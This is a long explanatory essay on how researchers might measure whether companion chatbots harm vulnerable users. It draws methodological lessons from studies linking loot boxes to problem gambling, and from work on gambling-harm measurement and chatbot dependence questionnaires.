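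Even age is hard to establish. Children can type in a false date of birth. Identity documents are more reliable, but some people have none and others won't give them to a chatbot company. Software can estimate age from a face or a writing style, but a two-year error that is harmless for a 40-year-old can misclassify a 16-year-old as an adult. Regulators may still reject weak checks. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's owner €5 million in 2025, partly for failing to verify ages properly.

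Researchers can assess people's mental health with a short clinical questionnaire. This is usually better than guessing, but a high score is not a diagnosis, and people with the worst mental health may be the least likely to respond.

A company can also infer vulnerability from conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude. Their classifier graded each conversation from "none" to "severe", with "severe" covering acute crises and immediate dangers. Across all the traits they studied, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of "moderate" counts as a match for "severe". The classifier also rated each conversation separately, so if a person mentioned their troubles in one conversation and asked for a recipe in the next, it would miss their vulnerability in the second.

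These mistakes usually make the differential effect look smaller than it is, because each group ends up containing people who belong in the other. Suppose that 500 of the coaching app's 10,000 users are vulnerable. A questionnaire correctly flags 400 of them but also flags 950 of the other 9,500 users. Only 30% of the flagged group is really vulnerable, along with about 1% of the unflagged group. If the mistakes are unrelated to how much the app affects people, then:

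measured difference = true difference × (vulnerable share of flagged group − vulnerable share of unflagged group)

With unrounded shares, the measured difference is 0.30 × 0.285, or about 0.09 SD. Even with a reasonably accurate questionnaire, the study would report less than a third of the true difference. A small measured difference is therefore poor evidence of safety unless the researchers know how accurately they sorted people.

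Misclassifying users can also exaggerate the difference in harm between vulnerable users and others. If a classifier reads conversations held during the study, it may flag people because the chatbot has upset them. The flagged group will then look badly harmed even if its members were no more vulnerable than anyone else at the start.

Identifying vulnerable users more accurately requires more personal information, and a list of lonely or indebted users is what a company would need to exploit them. Sharma and colleagues limited the intrusion by having software summarise groups of conversations, which also prevented them from following individuals over time. In a trial, volunteers could give their answers to outside researchers without the company ever seeing them. This protects people better, though volunteers may differ from ordinary users.

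### Choosing the comparison system

Suppose lonely users of a companion app score 60 on a 100-point loneliness scale when they join and 50 three months later. Similar people with no chatbot go from 60 to 52, and others who use a version without messages pleading with them to stay go from 60 to 42. The app's users are 10 points better off than when they started, 2 points better off than with no chatbot, and 8 points worse off than with the version without those messages.

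Philosophers discuss the same problem using the example of a lost hiker who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off than if no seller had come along, but worse off than if the price had been fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the choice of baseline probably matters little to the overall moral verdict, but it can determine whether a measurement counts the sale as a benefit or a harm.

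The user's starting point is the worst baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues point out that people change even when nobody manipulates them, and often for the better. Lonely people may also install a companion app at a low point, when they were likely to improve anyway. Comparing the chatbot with no chatbot helps a parent decide whether to allow one. The best comparison for measuring exploitation is usually the same service without the suspected conduct, because it isolates that conduct and shows what the company could have offered instead.

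The choice of comparison system is open to abuse. A company could find no effect by comparing its app with last year's version, which sent users just as many pleas, while a critic could compare the app with a hypothetical perfect chatbot. Investigators should name and justify the comparison system before they see any results.

A study that takes a companion chatbot away from attached users would measure their grief along with the effects of living without it. Joshi and colleagues report that when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one user called the loss "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". Researchers can avoid mixing grief with the other effects by recruiting new users or by following people long enough for the grief to fade.

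### The objection from paternalism

Calling people vulnerable can encourage others to make decisions for them. Rogers and colleagues describe how medical researchers excluded children, pregnant women, old people and people with mental illnesses from studies to protect them, which left doctors with less information about how to treat them. A company could likewise bar lonely adults from a companion chatbot they value.

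But measuring harm in a group does not require restricting its members. Refusing to measure it would repeat the researchers' mistake, because nobody would learn how the product affects the people most at risk. Rogers and colleagues also argue that protection should strengthen people's control over their own lives wherever possible. Joshi and colleagues recommend several measures that do this, such as an easy way to end a conversation, summaries of time spent, and simulated emotion that stays off until the user turns it on. A company can offer these to everyone without labelling anyone as vulnerable.

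The objection is stronger when a company acts on individual labels. In the questionnaire example, 950 of the 1,350 flagged people were not vulnerable, so a company that restricted every flagged account would restrict the wrong person about 70% of the time. The results could still support a cautious comparison between groups.

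## What loot box research found and how far it shows causation

Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly found that players with gambling problems spend more on loot boxes than other players do, but nobody has yet shown that loot boxes cause gambling problems. Loot boxes probably attract people who already have these problems, and several studies suggest that young players who buy loot boxes are more likely to gamble later.

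### The surveys

In *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (2018), Zendle and Cairns asked 7,422 adult players how much they spent on loot boxes each month and gave them the PGSI, a nine-question index of gambling problems. On average, players with no symptoms chose a spending band around $5, and the 104 problem gamblers chose one around $30. The gap was much smaller for other in-game purchases, such as a costume picked from a shop.

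Players knew from the recruitment message that the survey was about loot boxes and gambling. Those with strong views or bad experiences may have been keener to take part, and others may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. So the same two researchers repeated the survey without revealing its purpose in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2019). They recruited 1,172 American players through Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, and described the survey as one about spending on games. They mixed the gambling questions into a set about impulsiveness and removed 119 people who guessed the topic. The link was almost as strong as before. Problem gamblers had spent an average of $38.24 on loot boxes in the past month, compared with $11.14 for players with no symptoms.

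Both surveys left out children. In *Adolescents and loot boxes*, Zendle, Meyer and Over (2019) surveyed 1,155 players aged 16 to 18, using a gambling questionnaire written for teenagers, and found a stronger link than in adults. When asked why they bought loot boxes, 22% of buyers mentioned an advantage in the game and 16% mentioned the fun or thrill of opening the box.

The three surveys reported the strength of the link as η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in one measure that goes with differences in another. It was 0.054 in the first survey, 0.051 in the replication and 0.120 among adolescents. In the first survey, players' gambling categories accounted for about 5% of the variation in how they ranked on loot box spending. The adolescent figure is the square of a correlation of 0.347, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

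In the replication's data, a randomly chosen problem gambler would have spent more on loot boxes than a randomly chosen player with no symptoms of problem gambling about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. With no link, the figure would be 50%. Loot box spending is therefore a poor way to tell whether a particular player has a gambling problem, though a link of this size could matter across millions of players.

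*Beyond loot boxes* explains that researchers often call an effect "clinically significant" if η² is above 0.04. Zendle and Cairns add that the link between loot box spending and problem gambling is stronger than the links earlier studies found between problem gambling and depression or major drug problems. These comparisons show how closely two things go together, but they don't measure how much harm anyone suffers. The difference in spending is often modest. In *The relationship between problem gambling, excessive gaming, psychological distress and spending*, Drummond, Sauer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,049 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United States and found that problem gamblers spent about $13 more a month on loot boxes. They excluded 15 people who had spent more than $104.20 in the month, as planned before they saw the data. This was a sensible way to stop a few extreme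 answers from dominating the average, but in a study of exploitation those 15 people might matter most.

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies, found a similar link. The correlation between loot box spending and problem gambling was 0.26, meaning the two share about 7% of their variation. In *The role of microtransactions in Internet Gaming Disorder and Gambling Disorder*, Raneri, Montag and colleagues (2022) systematically reviewed the research and concluded that loot boxes seemed riskier than other in-game purchases. Almost all the studies they found had questioned people only once.

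Careless answers could produce the same false link each time a survey is repeated. In the replication, 18% of players scored as problem gamblers, compared with 2.4% of British adults. Someone who answers the PGSI at random will score 13.5 on average, above the cut-off of 8, and may also enter an arbitrary sum for loot box spending. A few such people could create a link where none exists. Zendle (2019), in *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed*, discarded 91 people who reported spending more in a single session than in the whole month, and 58 of them had scored as problem gamblers. Careless answers are unlikely to explain the whole link, because the first survey found an equally strong one among unpaid volunteers, only 1.4% of whom scored as problem gamblers.

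### Whether heavy buyers are worse off

Etchells, Morgan and Quintana (2022) surveyed 2,728 players and reported the result in their paper's title, *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing*. But the amount a player spends doesn't by itself show whether they were harmed, because $50 is trivial to some players and a week's food to others. In *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress*, Drummond, Hall and colleagues (2025) therefore reanalysed the same data with spending expressed as a share of each player's disposable income.

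Measuring spending as a share of disposable income changed the result. Players who spent all their disposable income on loot boxes were about twice as likely to be extremely distressed as players who spent none of it, after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and the amount spent. When they also adjusted for gambling problems, the difference shrank and could have been due to chance. Only about 1.4% of players spent half or more of their disposable income on loot boxes. The researchers found no such pattern in a Chinese survey, which had used a shorter distress questionnaire. The evidence that loot boxes are bad for mental health is therefore mixed, but the reanalysis gives a good reason to measure spending against what people can afford.

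### How much of the money comes from people with gambling problems

Games companies seldom publish what individual players spend, so most estimates of revenue come from surveys too. In *Heavy spenders in digital games*, Meschik, Hammer and colleagues (2026) surveyed Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19, of whom 818 had spent money in games during the past year. The top tenth of these spenders accounted for 61.4% of the money, and their families were no better off than those of the other spenders. The 32 pupils with probable gambling disorder were 3.9% of the spenders but accounted for 14.7% of the spending. That works out at about €640 each for the year, compared with about €150 each for the other spenders.

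Most of the heavy spenders' money came from pupils with no detected gambling problem. Heavy spenders accounted for 61.4% of all spending and the 32 pupils with a detected gambling problem for 14.7%, so even if all 32 were heavy spenders, they contributed less than a quarter of the heavy spenders' money. The 14.7% is also uncertain, because it depends heavily on whether the gambling group included the pupil who reported the largest sum, €12,000, or nearly 9% of the total. The researchers had to use an unvalidated German translation of the gambling questionnaire, and they gave it only to the 103 spenders who had gambled for money. They also counted all in-game purchases, not only loot boxes.

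Estimates of this kind depend on how many problem gamblers the sample contains. Judging from the group averages in the 2019 replication, problem gamblers accounted for about 34% of loot box spending. If they had made up 2.4% of the players, as they do of British adults, and had each spent the same amount, their share would have been about 6%. Their share of the industry's loot box revenue could therefore be very different from the third found in that sample.

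Using a company's own records avoids errors of memory and recruitment. *What Makes Players Pay?* (Amano and Simonov, 2024) used data from a mobile game, which had 2.5 million players according to Columbia Business School, to compare regular players with high spenders. An earlier version of the study, *A Welfare Analysis of Gambling in Video Games*, estimated how much of a loot box's value to players came from the usefulness of its contents in the game. Most players opened loot boxes mainly for that reason, but for high spenders, usefulness accounted for only 3% of the value. This fits the suspicion that heavy buyers enjoy the draw itself, but spending records can't show which of them had gambling problems.

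### Three explanations for one link

Zendle sets out three explanations for the link between loot boxes and problem gambling.

- **Loot boxes cause gambling problems.** Occasional wins teach players to find games of chance exciting, and some of them go on to gamble.
- **Gambling problems cause loot box spending.** People who can't control their gambling spend on loot boxes for the same reasons that they spend on slot machines.
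- **Some people overspend on everything.** Problem gamblers tend to be impulsive, so they may buy too much of whatever a game sells, random or not.

The adolescent survey gives some reason to doubt that impulsiveness explains the link between loot box spending and problem gambling. Impulsiveness had a correlation of only 0.061 with loot box spending and 0.201 with problem gambling. If it alone connected the two, their correlation would be roughly 0.061 × 0.201, or 0.01, far below the observed 0.347. However, the researchers measured impulsiveness with just five yes-or-no questions, and a cruder measure makes any correlation look weaker.

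Other in-game purchases provide a more direct check, because general overspending should affect them as much as loot boxes. In the first survey, their link with problem gambling was tiny (η² of 0.004), and among adolescents it was about a quarter as strong as the link for loot boxes. The replication was less clear. The link for other purchases was half as strong as for loot boxes, but one test found no evidence that the two differed. In dollars, problem gamblers' extra spending was larger on other items (about $39 a month) than on loot boxes (about $27), although a few big spenders made both averages very uncertain. General overspending probably explains part of the link between loot boxes and problem gambling.

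Spending on random rewards isn't always linked to problem gambling. Players of collectible card games buy sealed "booster packs" without knowing which cards are inside. Zendle, Walasek and colleagues (2021), in *Links between problem gambling and spending on booster packs*, surveyed 726 of these players and found almost no connection between the two. They suggest this may be because cards take longer to buy and open, there are no flashing lights, and players can trade for cards. If they are right, speed and presentation may matter as much as chance. This weakens the popular comparison between chatbots and slot machines, which relies heavily on chatbots' replies being unpredictable.

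### The argument that either direction is bad

Zendle and Cairns argue that there is good reason to regulate loot boxes whether they cause gambling problems or merely attract people who already have them. The boxes would either be doing serious harm or letting companies make money from their customers' disorder. Drummond and colleagues made much the same argument in 2025.

This is a good reply to the objection that the surveys show "only a correlation". But it doesn't fully establish exploitation, at least if exploitation requires that people end up worse off. A problem gambler who spends $38 a month on loot boxes might otherwise have lost more at a casino, in which case the loot boxes left them better off. To settle this, researchers would need to know how players would otherwise have spent the money.

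The direction of causation also affects what a government should do. If loot boxes turn players into gamblers, the priority is to keep loot boxes away from children who don't yet have a problem. If they mainly attract existing gamblers, a spending cap would be more useful. Columbia Business School reports that the study of mobile game players supported caps. If some people simply overspend on everything, rules about loot boxes alone would miss much of the problem. Meschik and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their survey.

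### Removing loot boxes from a game

In March 2019, *Heroes of the Storm*, a free online battle game, stopped selling loot boxes. Players could still earn them by playing and buy items of their choice. Zendle surveyed players in the last days before the change and again about two months later, asking how much they had spent in the game over the past month. If problem gamblers overspend on everything, they should have moved their money to the remaining items and spent about as much in total as before.

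| Gambling category | Players | Average monthly spending before | Average monthly spending after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | 59 | $8.47 | $8.47 |
| Low risk | 29 | $11.37 | $6.58 |
| Moderate risk | 9 | $21.11 | $38.88 |
| Problem gambling | 15 | $83.86 | $48.46 |

Problem gamblers' spending fell by $35 a month, while players with no symptoms spent the same amount as before. This is some evidence that selling loot boxes had led problem gamblers to spend more in the game. It goes further than the earlier surveys because something had changed between the two measurements.

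The result is shaky, however, because it depends on 15 problem gamblers. Their spending fell by about $530 in total, and Zendle mentions individuals whose spending fell by hundreds of dollars, so two or three people could account for most of the drop. Whether the drop was statistically significant depended on the method. Because there were four groups to test, Zendle lowered the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.012. Comparing averages gave a p-value of 0.029, which is above that threshold, while comparing ranks gave 0.008, which is below it. The people discarded at the start for impossible answers also included 58 apparent problem gamblers, nearly four times as many as the 15 analysed. When Zendle put such people back in, problem gamblers still spent less after the change, but so did low-risk gamblers.

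The study also had no comparison group of people playing a similar game that had kept its loot boxes. A new character or a seasonal sale could have affected spending in one month and not the other. Problem gamblers may also have moved their spending to a different game. Because Zendle measured gambling problems only once, the study can't show whether removing loot boxes reduced anyone's gambling problems.

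### Following players over time

If loot boxes lead to gambling, people who buy them should be more likely to start gambling later. Gabriel Brooks and Luke Clark tested this in 2023 with young adults from Britain, North America and Australia. Among those who did not gamble at first, people who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to be gambling six months later. Spending on items with known contents did not predict this. A six-month Spanish study of adolescents found that loot box buyers went on to gamble more online and had more symptoms of problem gambling.

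Brooks and Clark then repeated their study with Lucas Palmer in British Columbia, in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025). They recruited players aged 19 to 25, mainly through Reddit, and removed 60% of the initial sample as bots or unreliable answers. That left 83 people who said they did not gamble. Six months later, 54 of them answered again, seven of whom had started gambling.

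With only seven cases, the main test was inconclusive. Each doubling of loot box spending was associated with a 31% rise in the odds of starting to gamble, but the plausible range ran from a 10% fall to a 120% rise. The team also ran a Bayesian analysis, which updates earlier evidence with new data. In this analysis, the data were about seven times as likely if loot boxes predicted gambling as if they didn't. This is weaker support than it sounds, because its starting assumptions came from the 2023 study. The new data are compatible with the earlier result, but a sample of 54 people could add only a little evidence.

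The link with later gambling expenditure was stronger. People who had spent more on loot boxes reported spending more on gambling six months later, even after adjustment for their other in-game purchases, and the ordinary test supported this without the earlier data. But it isn't entirely clear what the study measured as gambling. The researchers asked "Do you currently gamble?" without giving a time frame or specifying real money, and 35 of the 83 people classed as non-gamblers had gambled before. The average expenditure at follow-up is also far too high to have come only from the seven people who said they were gambling, which means many who said they weren't must have reported spending money on it. The people who dropped out had spent more on loot boxes than those who stayed, so the study lost some of its most relevant participants.

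Siste, King and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder*, searched for studies that had followed people over time and found 12 among 181 studies with data. In all five studies of adolescents, early exposure to gambling-like features or gambling advertisements predicted later gambling problems. Of the four adult studies that tested whether people moved from gaming to gambling, two found that they did.

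Adolescents may be more easily drawn into gambling than adults, but nine studies are too few to show it. Both negative results came from studies of adults, which would happen by chance about one time in six if age made no difference. The studies also covered a range of exposures, including betting with game items, so not all nine tested loot boxes. Two of the studies tested both directions and found that gaming predicted later gambling but gambling did not predict later gaming, which counts somewhat against the idea that gamblers simply take up games.

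Even a large study of this kind would leave doubt about whether loot boxes lead to gambling. A 15-year-old who enjoys risk can buy loot boxes now but may have to wait years to enter a casino legally. That person would then buy loot boxes before gambling even if the loot boxes had no influence on the gambling. Drummond and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that personality could explain the pattern. Adjusting for personality statistically helps only if researchers have measured the right traits.

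### A laboratory experiment and a national ban

Random assignment prevents people's personalities from influencing which kind of game they play. In *No effect of short term exposure to gambling like reward systems*, D'Amico, Drummond and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 153 adults to one of three versions of a puzzle game in which players match coloured sweets. One version let players spend coins earned in the game on random rewards, another let them see what they were buying, and the third had no rewards. After 20 minutes of play, everyone took a standard test of risk-taking in which people pump up a virtual balloon, gaining more with each pump but losing the gains if it bursts.

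The three groups took similar risks. The data were 4 to 11 times as likely if the version made no difference as if it did, depending on which versions the researchers compared. People with more gambling symptoms didn't react differently either. Yet the usual link between loot boxes and gambling problems still appeared in these participants, whose risk-taking had not responded to loot boxes. Those who reported riskier past use of loot boxes also had more severe gambling problems, with a correlation of 0.35.

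D'Amico and colleagues say that their data "speak against" the idea of loot boxes as a gateway to gambling, but also that they tested only one way loot boxes might lead to gambling. The narrower statement is better supported, because nobody in the experiment could lose real money, the players were 25 on average, and 20 minutes is very short compared with years of play. With 51 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small effect. It is still some evidence against the idea that a brief encounter with random rewards makes people reckless.

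A national ban could provide a much larger test, since it would affect everyone in one country and nobody across the border. Belgium's gambling law prohibits all paid in-game purchases with random contents, but Meschik and colleagues cite research in which more than 80% of the highest-earning apps there still offered loot boxes. *Widespread Suspected Illegal Advertising of Paid Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games* reports a search of Meta's public advertisement archive for companies promoting them in Belgium despite the ban. Comparing Belgian players with Dutch or French ones would therefore reveal little about the effect of removing loot boxes. Research on the ban has mostly examined whether companies obey it, and its effect on players' gambling remains unknown. If the EU adopts the ban it is considering for minors, researchers should start measuring before it takes effect.

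### Lessons for chatbot research

Suppose a survey finds that lonely people spend more time than others with companion chatbots. The chatbots might make people lonely, lonely people might seek them out, or lonely people might spend more time on everything online. The last possibility is the easiest to check, because researchers only have to add survey questions about other apps. To distinguish between the other two, they should recruit people who are about to start using a chatbot, measure their loneliness first and then follow them.

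Following people over time helps only if enough vulnerable people remain at the end. The first loot box survey surveyed 7,422 players to find 104 problem gamblers, and later studies drew conclusions from groups as small as 15 and seven people. A chatbot study of 1,000 users, 5% of them vulnerable, would start with 50 vulnerable people and finish with about 33 if it lost participants at the same rate as the British Columbia study. It would do better to recruit more vulnerable people from the start and compare them with a similar number of other users.

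Researchers should also get usage data from companies wherever they can. Nearly a quarter of the responses to the first *Heroes of the Storm* survey contained impossible spending figures, and there is little reason to think people remember their hours with a chatbot any better. *Regulating Loot Boxes as Gambling* calls on games companies to publish spending data and cooperate with independent researchers. Chatbot companies could do the same with records of use. But the mobile game study shows that such records identify the heaviest users without showing who is unwell, so they are not enough on their own. The most useful data would come from volunteers who fill in questionnaires and let researchers match their answers to the company's records.

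Finally, researchers should preregister their studies by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. The adolescent loot box survey did this for 12 hypotheses. With 12 independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, there is a 46% chance of at least one false positive, so the researchers lowered the threshold to about 0.004. Several results met the usual threshold but not the lower one, including one about boxes that show players what they nearly won. A chatbot study could involve even more tests, since it might compare measures such as time, messages and notifications with outcomes such as loneliness, sleep and mood.

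Preregistration also makes it harder to cite a mixed result as a clear one. *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk*, a 2026 study, cites the British Columbia research as finding that loot box spending predicted who would start gambling. The Bayesian test supported this, but the ordinary one did not. Palmer and colleagues reported both results, but they had not preregistered the study, so no plan set beforehand which test should count.

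## Measuring harm in the individual user

A preregistered study has to specify which outcome will count as harm, and gambling researchers have argued for years about what that outcome should be. Many used the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) because they already had it. But the PGSI mixes signs that people have lost control of their gambling with damage the gambling has done to them, and several new questionnaires about chatbots have the same flaw.

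### Symptoms and harms in gambling

Going back another day to win back losses is a symptom of problem gambling, while falling behind on the rent is a harm. They often occur together, but a rich person can chase losses every weekend without running short of money, and a poorer person can lose the rent in a single impulsive bet. The Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) adds together answers to questions about both symptoms and harms, so a score of 8 doesn't show how much harm a person has suffered.

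The Gambling Commission's *Understanding the adverse consequences of gambling* (2025) describes new survey questions that measure only harm. Some cover problems that range from slight to serious, such as spending less on everyday items. Others cover four severe harms: relationship breakdown, violence, crime and major financial loss. Of 9,200 people who had gambled in the past four weeks, 15% reported at least one problem from the first group and 2.1% at least one severe harm. Even among people who scored 0 on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), about 2% said that gambling had damaged their finances or work.

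*The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) describes the Short Gambling Harms Screen as the most widely used harm scale. Its ten yes-or-no questions, drawn from a list of 72 harms, cover harms such as having less spending money, saving less and regretting one's gambling. Scores on the ten questions correlate at 0.94 with scores on the full list, partly because the full list includes those ten.

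Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2022) object that many of the harms that low-risk gamblers report are opportunity costs. A gambler has less money for other things after placing a bet, just as anyone does after buying a cinema ticket. Supporters of the scale replied with a survey of 1,742 people in Victoria, Australia. Those who reported any of five disputed harms had lower wellbeing and more distress on average. This supports using the questions as warning signs, but it doesn't show that having less spending money is harmful in itself.

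Mild harms can also be better than severe ones for ranking people. In a study of Indigenous Australians that Browne and colleagues cite, 0.9% of gamblers without problems reported household arguments over gambling, compared with 44.7% of problem gamblers. For separation or divorce, the figures were 0.3% and 21.5%. A scale that included only severe harms would miss most of the people with serious problems.

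### Bank and health records

People with gambling problems are poor at reporting what they spend, so some researchers use bank records instead. *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes* (Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues) used anonymous data from Lloyds Banking Group, a large British bank. In a random sample of about 102,000 customers, 43% made at least one electronic gambling payment in 2018. The median gambler spent £125 that year, but the mean was £1,345 because a few people spent much more.

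Customers who put a larger share of their spending into gambling had more financial trouble. For every ten-percentage-point increase in that share, the rate of payday loans rose by about half, from 0.97% to 1.47%, and the rate of missed mortgage payments nearly doubled. Heavier gamblers also spent less on hobbies and social activities, and more often bought things between 1am and 5am, which suggests that they were sleeping badly. Based on records of 6.5 million customers, an estimated 50 in 10,000 women aged 44 who didn't gamble would die within five years, compared with 69 in 10,000 of those who gambled 30% of their spending.

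These records can't show that gambling caused the harm. The team measured most financial outcomes a month after the gambling, but a customer's troubles may have started long before the gambling. The data also left out cash bets and causes of death, and the researchers couldn't identify divorces.

Adjusting for other differences between people helps, but it can also hide harm. *Suicide and Mortality in Individuals with Gambling Disorder and Matched Case controls*, a study of Swedish health records, reports that 1.2% of people diagnosed with gambling disorder died by suicide, compared with 0.3% of similar people without the diagnosis. Once the researchers accounted for factors such as substance use and education, gambling disorder no longer clearly predicted suicide. But if gambling losses drive someone to drink, adjusting for substance use hides part of the harm that gambling caused.

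In *The relationship between gambling behaviour and gambling-related harm*, Zendle and Newall (2024) recruited volunteers who both shared their bank data and answered the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) questionnaire. Boering, Jones and colleagues, in *A scoping review of routinely collected linked data*, found only 17 gambling studies that linked routine records, so chatbot researchers who match questionnaires to usage logs will have few examples to follow.

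### Who bears most of the harm

Gambling researchers disagree about whether most harm falls on the few people with severe problems or on the many with milder ones. They call the second possibility the prevention paradox, because treating only the severe cases would leave most of the harm in place. Each group's share depends on a simple product:

total harm in a group = number of people × average harm per person

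The dispute is mostly about the average harm. In earlier studies, people read descriptions of life with gambling problems and judged how bad it would be. *Benchmarking gambling screens to health-state utility* (Browne, Russell and colleagues, 2022) instead compared the health that 2,603 Australian gamblers reported. The researchers weighted the data to make the groups similar in age, income and other respects, and adjusted for conditions such as anxiety. Both approaches score health from 0, a state as bad as death, to 1, full health.

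The table applies both sets of estimates to Victoria, where surveys put 9.7% of gamblers in the low-risk band of the PGSI, 3.5% in the moderate-risk band and 1.1% in the problem gambling band.

| Average health loss per person, in the same order | Low-risk share of harm | Moderate-risk share | Problem gambling share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged from descriptions: 0.13, 0.29, 0.44 | 45.7% | 36.8% | 17.5% |
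| Measured in gamblers: 0.005, 0.050, 0.099 | 14.6% | 52.6% | 32.8% |
| Measured, but counting the low-risk loss as zero | 0% | 61.6% | 38.4% |

The last row is defensible because the measured loss among low-risk gamblers was small enough to be due to chance. Low-risk gamblers bear nearly half of the harm or none of it, depending on the estimates. Problem gamblers don't bear most of the harm in any row.

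Counting only severe harms reverses that result. In the Gambling Commission's survey, fewer than 4% of recent gamblers scored 8 or more on the PGSI. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that this group made up 72% to 82% of the people reporting each severe harm, but only 32% to 40% of those reporting each type of ordinary harm. The figures for ordinary harms may still be too high, because three of the questions about them come from the PGSI.

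Delfabbro and King (2017) point out in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling* that yes-or-no questions also understate harm in the worst-affected group. Someone who argues with their partner every night counts the same as someone who argued once. Browne and colleagues propose measuring how much wellbeing each person has lost instead of sorting people into "harmed" and "not harmed". This is better, but someone must still decide how much a sleepless month matters compared with a divorce. A chatbot study should therefore report how many users are slightly, moderately and severely worse off, so that readers who weigh harms differently can work out their own totals.

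### Questionnaires about chatbot dependence

Researchers have quickly written dependence scales for chatbots. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) lists three others published in 2025, and *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth. The table compares six questionnaires that researchers have used.

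| Questionnaire | What the questions cover | People studied | Could a keen but unharmed user score high? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic use (11 questions) | Preoccupation, rising use, failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep, neglected tasks | Adults | Yes, on several questions |
| Emotional dependence (5 questions) | Feeling empty or unable to cope without the chatbot | Adults | Probably not |
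| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale (8 questions) | Excessive trust, compulsive use, difficulty managing without it | Mainly students and other adults | Yes, if they rely on it for work |
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale (20 questions) | Loss of control, withdrawal, use to improve mood, negative effects | Chinese college students | On the mood questions |
| AI Dependence Scale (22 questions) | Emotional need, delegating tasks, asking before thinking, loss of control | Undergraduates | Yes, by delegating a lot |
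| Affective dependence scale | Craving and emotional reliance on AI | Adolescents | Possibly |

The first two come from a randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Each of the 11 problematic-use questions has a score from 1 to 5. Suppose one student thinks about the chatbot constantly, opens it without meaning to, uses it more each week and turns to it when anxious. Another has failed to cut down, lost interest in old hobbies, put off schoolwork and lost sleep. If each student strongly agrees with the four statements that describe them and strongly disagrees with the other seven, both score 27 out of 55. The first may just be excited about a new hobby, but the second needs help.

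Scale developers usually test whether people answer related questions consistently. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* reports a consistency score (reliability) of 0.93 out of 1 for the 22-question scale. This test is easy to pass, though, and 22 questions about how much people enjoy chatbots would probably pass it too. Chen and colleagues went further by interviewing users before writing their questions and then checking, with a new group of students, that the answers fell into the four expected categories. For a study of harm, it matters more whether high scorers are doing badly in ways that other people can see, such as missing school.

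*Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* notes that the eight-question scale has no clinical cut-off. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* treats scores on the scale as a measure of reliance, not as evidence of addiction. This is sensible, because people can rely on a tool such as a calculator without being addicted to it.

Evidence on under-18s is thin. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* describes the scale for adolescents, which began as questions about dependence in close human relationships. The researchers replaced references to partners with references to AI, asked five experts to review the wording and tried the questions out before the survey. Experts can judge from the wording whether a 13-year-old will understand a question, but not whether a high score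 means the child is in trouble.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept. Much of the research borrows symptoms from drug addiction, which risks treating ordinary habits as illness. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) raises a similar concern about questionnaires for schoolchildren that reduce several different symptoms to a single score.

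The scales may also miss problems that users notice themselves. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25. The 74 who said they felt dependent did not score as dependent on existing scales. Participants associated dependence with constant use, saving effort and handing tasks over, and some felt their abilities were fading. This doesn't prove the scales wrong, because people who say they are dependent may only mean that they use a chatbot a lot. But a study of teenagers should at least ask whether they can still do things without one.

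### Time spent, and what users report about it

Total use is an especially poor guide to harm when different kinds of use are associated with different outcomes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. People who used it more intensively reported higher wellbeing, but those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, particularly if they used it intensively. The survey can't show whether using a chatbot for companionship lowered their wellbeing, and people with few friends were more likely to use it that way.

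Users' descriptions of how they use chatbots may also differ from their chat histories. In the same survey, 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among the 237 who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that software classified as companionship. These users weren't necessarily hiding anything, because the survey allowed only one main reason, a single conversation was enough to be counted in the 92.9%, and some of the "companionship" was role-play.

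Errors in self-reported hours distort findings most when they depend on mood. If unhappy teenagers overestimate their use and happy ones don't, a survey will link heavy use to unhappiness even when both groups spend the same time online. Logs avoid this error but miss second accounts, other companies' chatbots and use on borrowed devices. Messages sent at 2am show that someone was awake, but not whether the chatbot kept them up or they turned to it because they couldn't sleep. Researchers should collect logs to measure the amount and timing of use, and ask users what they were doing and why.

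### General outcomes and benefits

Researchers can't use a dependence scale to compare chatbot users with non-users, because non-users have no chatbot to depend on. They can instead ask both groups general questions about mood, sleep and friendships. If they assign people to the groups at random, they can estimate the chatbot's effect by comparing the answers, without asking participants to judge what it caused.

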